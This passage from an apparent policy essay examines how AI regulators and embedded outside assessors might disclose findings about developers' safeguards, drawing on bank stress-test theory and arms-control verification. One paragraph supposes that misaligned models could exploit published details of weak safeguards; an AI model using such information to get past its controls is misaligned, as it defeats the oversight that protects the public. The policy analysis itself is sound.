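Redaction is also the easiest part to manipulate. A developer will press to remove anything embarrassing by calling it a security matter, and the regulator may agree to avoid a lawsuit. One remedy is for the regulator to state the type of reason for each redaction and whether the missing text matters to the conclusion. Observers told that a deleted passage was important to a finding of adequacy would at least know not to rely on the visible argument alone.

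### Assessors who may publish

The rule about marking important gaps comes from work on outside assessors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines arrangements in which independent evaluators work inside a developer with employee-like access. One METR evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, and METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident.

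Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of publication: nothing, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report with evidence. They warn that the bare statement could create a false sense of security if people took a developer's participation as proof of good practice. For a foreign observer, the statement may be almost no evidence of adequacy, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. It could even mislead, since a developer that chooses when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects a good result.

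They recommend a detailed report at least every three months. Under their proposal, the developer could make narrow redactions but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and the evaluator would keep editorial control. Practice has been less strict, and OpenAI was allowed to redact any non-public information from the report on its incident except an agreed description of the engagement. Newer arrangements differ between companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) gives six METR staff ongoing access and doesn't let the company veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) lets the company redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

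Some agreements might include an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of a review's findings but still requires its purpose and dates to be published. Such a clause may hide less than the developer hopes. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a review went badly, and that developers block 60 percent of bad reports and, for security reasons, 20 percent of good ones. If the findings aren't published, the observer's estimate that the review went badly rises to 43 percent. Dye's explanation for silence doesn't apply, because everyone knows the findings exist.

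An assessor can appeal to a regulator because it can publish a judgment that officials may not be free to publish themselves. The terms of the assessment are fixed before anyone knows the result, as commitment requires, and the assessor has a reputation to protect. The assessment takes up the developer's staff time and reduces its control over its secrets, and courts may find it easier to demand documents shared with an assessor. The assessor may also soften its findings to win repeat work, or the developer may define the scope to exclude its weakest system. Few evaluators are qualified, so it is difficult to rotate them, which is the usual remedy in auditing.

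Assessors could also create new confidential filings. Charnock and colleagues suggest that they raise particularly serious unresolved concerns with a government body in a largely unredacted report. A foreign ministry would probably want to read that report more than any other filing.

### The dispute over disclosure

Advocates of disclosure point out that outsiders can check little today. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found systemic opacity in key areas of the AI industry. It drew on the history of consumer products and energy to argue that government should combine companies' expertise with independent checks on their claims. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that disclosures create a record people can use to test later claims. Foreign observers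 need such a record even more than domestic ones do, because they can't summon witnesses or sue for documents.

Defenders of secrecy fear that publication will make companies less candid. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) cites theoretical work in which publication makes it harder for a bank regulator to collect information from banks. The same could happen with AI. If developers reported 90 percent of grave incidents in confidence but only 50 percent when reports were published, publication would let a foreign observer see half of the incidents instead of none. But the regulator, which can act on the reports, would no longer learn of 40 in every 100 incidents. It could limit this loss by publishing its own conclusions instead of the companies' filings, as the FDA now does with its refusal letters.

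The security worry is that describing a weak safeguard helps anyone who wants to get past it. Charnock and colleagues include misaligned models among those who might use the information, and they also think that news of a company shifting computing power to internal research could push its competitors to race. They propose publishing summaries and giving regulators the details. This is a sensible compromise for domestic purposes, but a foreign observer still has to guess the details from the summary and from what the regulator does next.

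The fear of market panic has the most developed theory behind it. In Goldstein and Leitner's model, banks protect themselves by sharing risks, and too much information destroys that protection, much as nobody can insure a house known to be about to burn down. Suppose a bank needs capital of 100 to avoid losses, and the market values each bank at the average for its group. If the average across all banks is above 100, the regulator needn't disclose anything. But suppose five banks have capital of 120, 110, 90, 80 and 60, an average of 92. With no disclosure all five fall short, and with full disclosure only the two strongest are safe. If the regulator instead gives the first four banks a high score and the last a low one, the high group averages exactly 100 and all four banks in it are safe.

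This is another case of Bayesian persuasion, and here it does some good. The regulator's task gets harder if banks know their own strength, because the bank with 120 may refuse to be treated as if it had 100. The regulator then has to sort banks into more groups and may have to disclose something even in good times.

Only part of this argument applies to AI. Confidence can rescue a weak bank, but a foreign ministry's confidence in a model with poor safeguards does not make the model safer. Grouping weak developers with strong ones would only conceal the weak ones. The argument applies better to the rival's response. If bad news would make the rival rush its own model or attack the developer's systems, the news adds to the danger, and a regulator has some reason to choose its timing and wording carefully. That is a reason to delay the news and leave out technical detail, but a poor reason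 to call inadequate safeguards adequate.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) identifies a further problem between rival states: an arms agreement has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival gains a military advantage, and often no arrangement does both. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. Many governments were never reassured, which contributed to the war in 2003. Likewise, a regulator's secrecy doesn't necessarily mean that it has something to hide.

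Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. Limits on large warships succeeded because spies could verify them without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman also note that voluntary reports may allow unintended inferences about what a state has left out. A foreign observer of AI regulators is trying to make the same kind of inference.

An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, applies their argument to AI but cautions against carrying it too far. Some arms agreements rest partly on an acceptance of parity, while a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no similar basis for restraint. Even so, Vaynman's later book on arms control describes adversaries who settled for light monitoring when domestic political change had made the future uncertain, so regulators needn't assume they must choose between intrusive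 inspection and no monitoring.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly worry about different things. An attacker gains most from knowing a filing's subject and technical detail, which point to the weakness. A foreign government that wants reassurance mostly needs to know whether the safeguards are adequate, and a regulator can state that in one sentence without describing them. In 2026, however, regulators confirmed incidents and listed the topics of their questions, but almost never said whether any developer's safeguards were good enough. Fixed wording on adequacy, backed by outside assessors, would expose fewer weaknesses and give advocates something they could check. It wouldn't fully answer the worry about candour, since a developer that fears losing the regulator's endorsement has a reason to report less.

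### Whether regulators may address foreign states

States created the IAEA to inform one another, and it reports its conclusions to them. No treaty gives an AI regulator a similar job. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, reports to the state's legislature and governor. The US Constitution leaves diplomacy largely to the federal government, so a state agency that tried to reassure China or the EU about an American model would have a weak legal basis for doing so. The European Commission is better placed, because it represents the EU abroad on many matters and the AI Act lets it share confidential information under suitable arrangements. But the task of its AI Office is to supervise companies, not to inform other governments.

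The advocates of California's approach don't ask for a diplomatic role either. Bommasani and colleagues hope the state will set an example for the world. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others treats other governments' need for assurance mainly as a matter for their own rules.

A regulator doesn't need a foreign mandate to inform other governments, because they can read the monthly statements or standard conclusions it publishes for its own citizens. But it probably can't justify adjusting those statements to suit a rival's threshold. In the example at the start, the 15 false reassurances in every 100 cases would also reach hospitals, banks and users at home, who would rely on safeguards that the regulator knew to be inadequate. A government that wants to tell a rival something different or more detailed should use its diplomats and a confidentiality agreement.

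California could try a modest version almost immediately. In its first annual report, the Office of Emergency Services could define each term, state which period and models the count covers, and promise to use the same words the following year.
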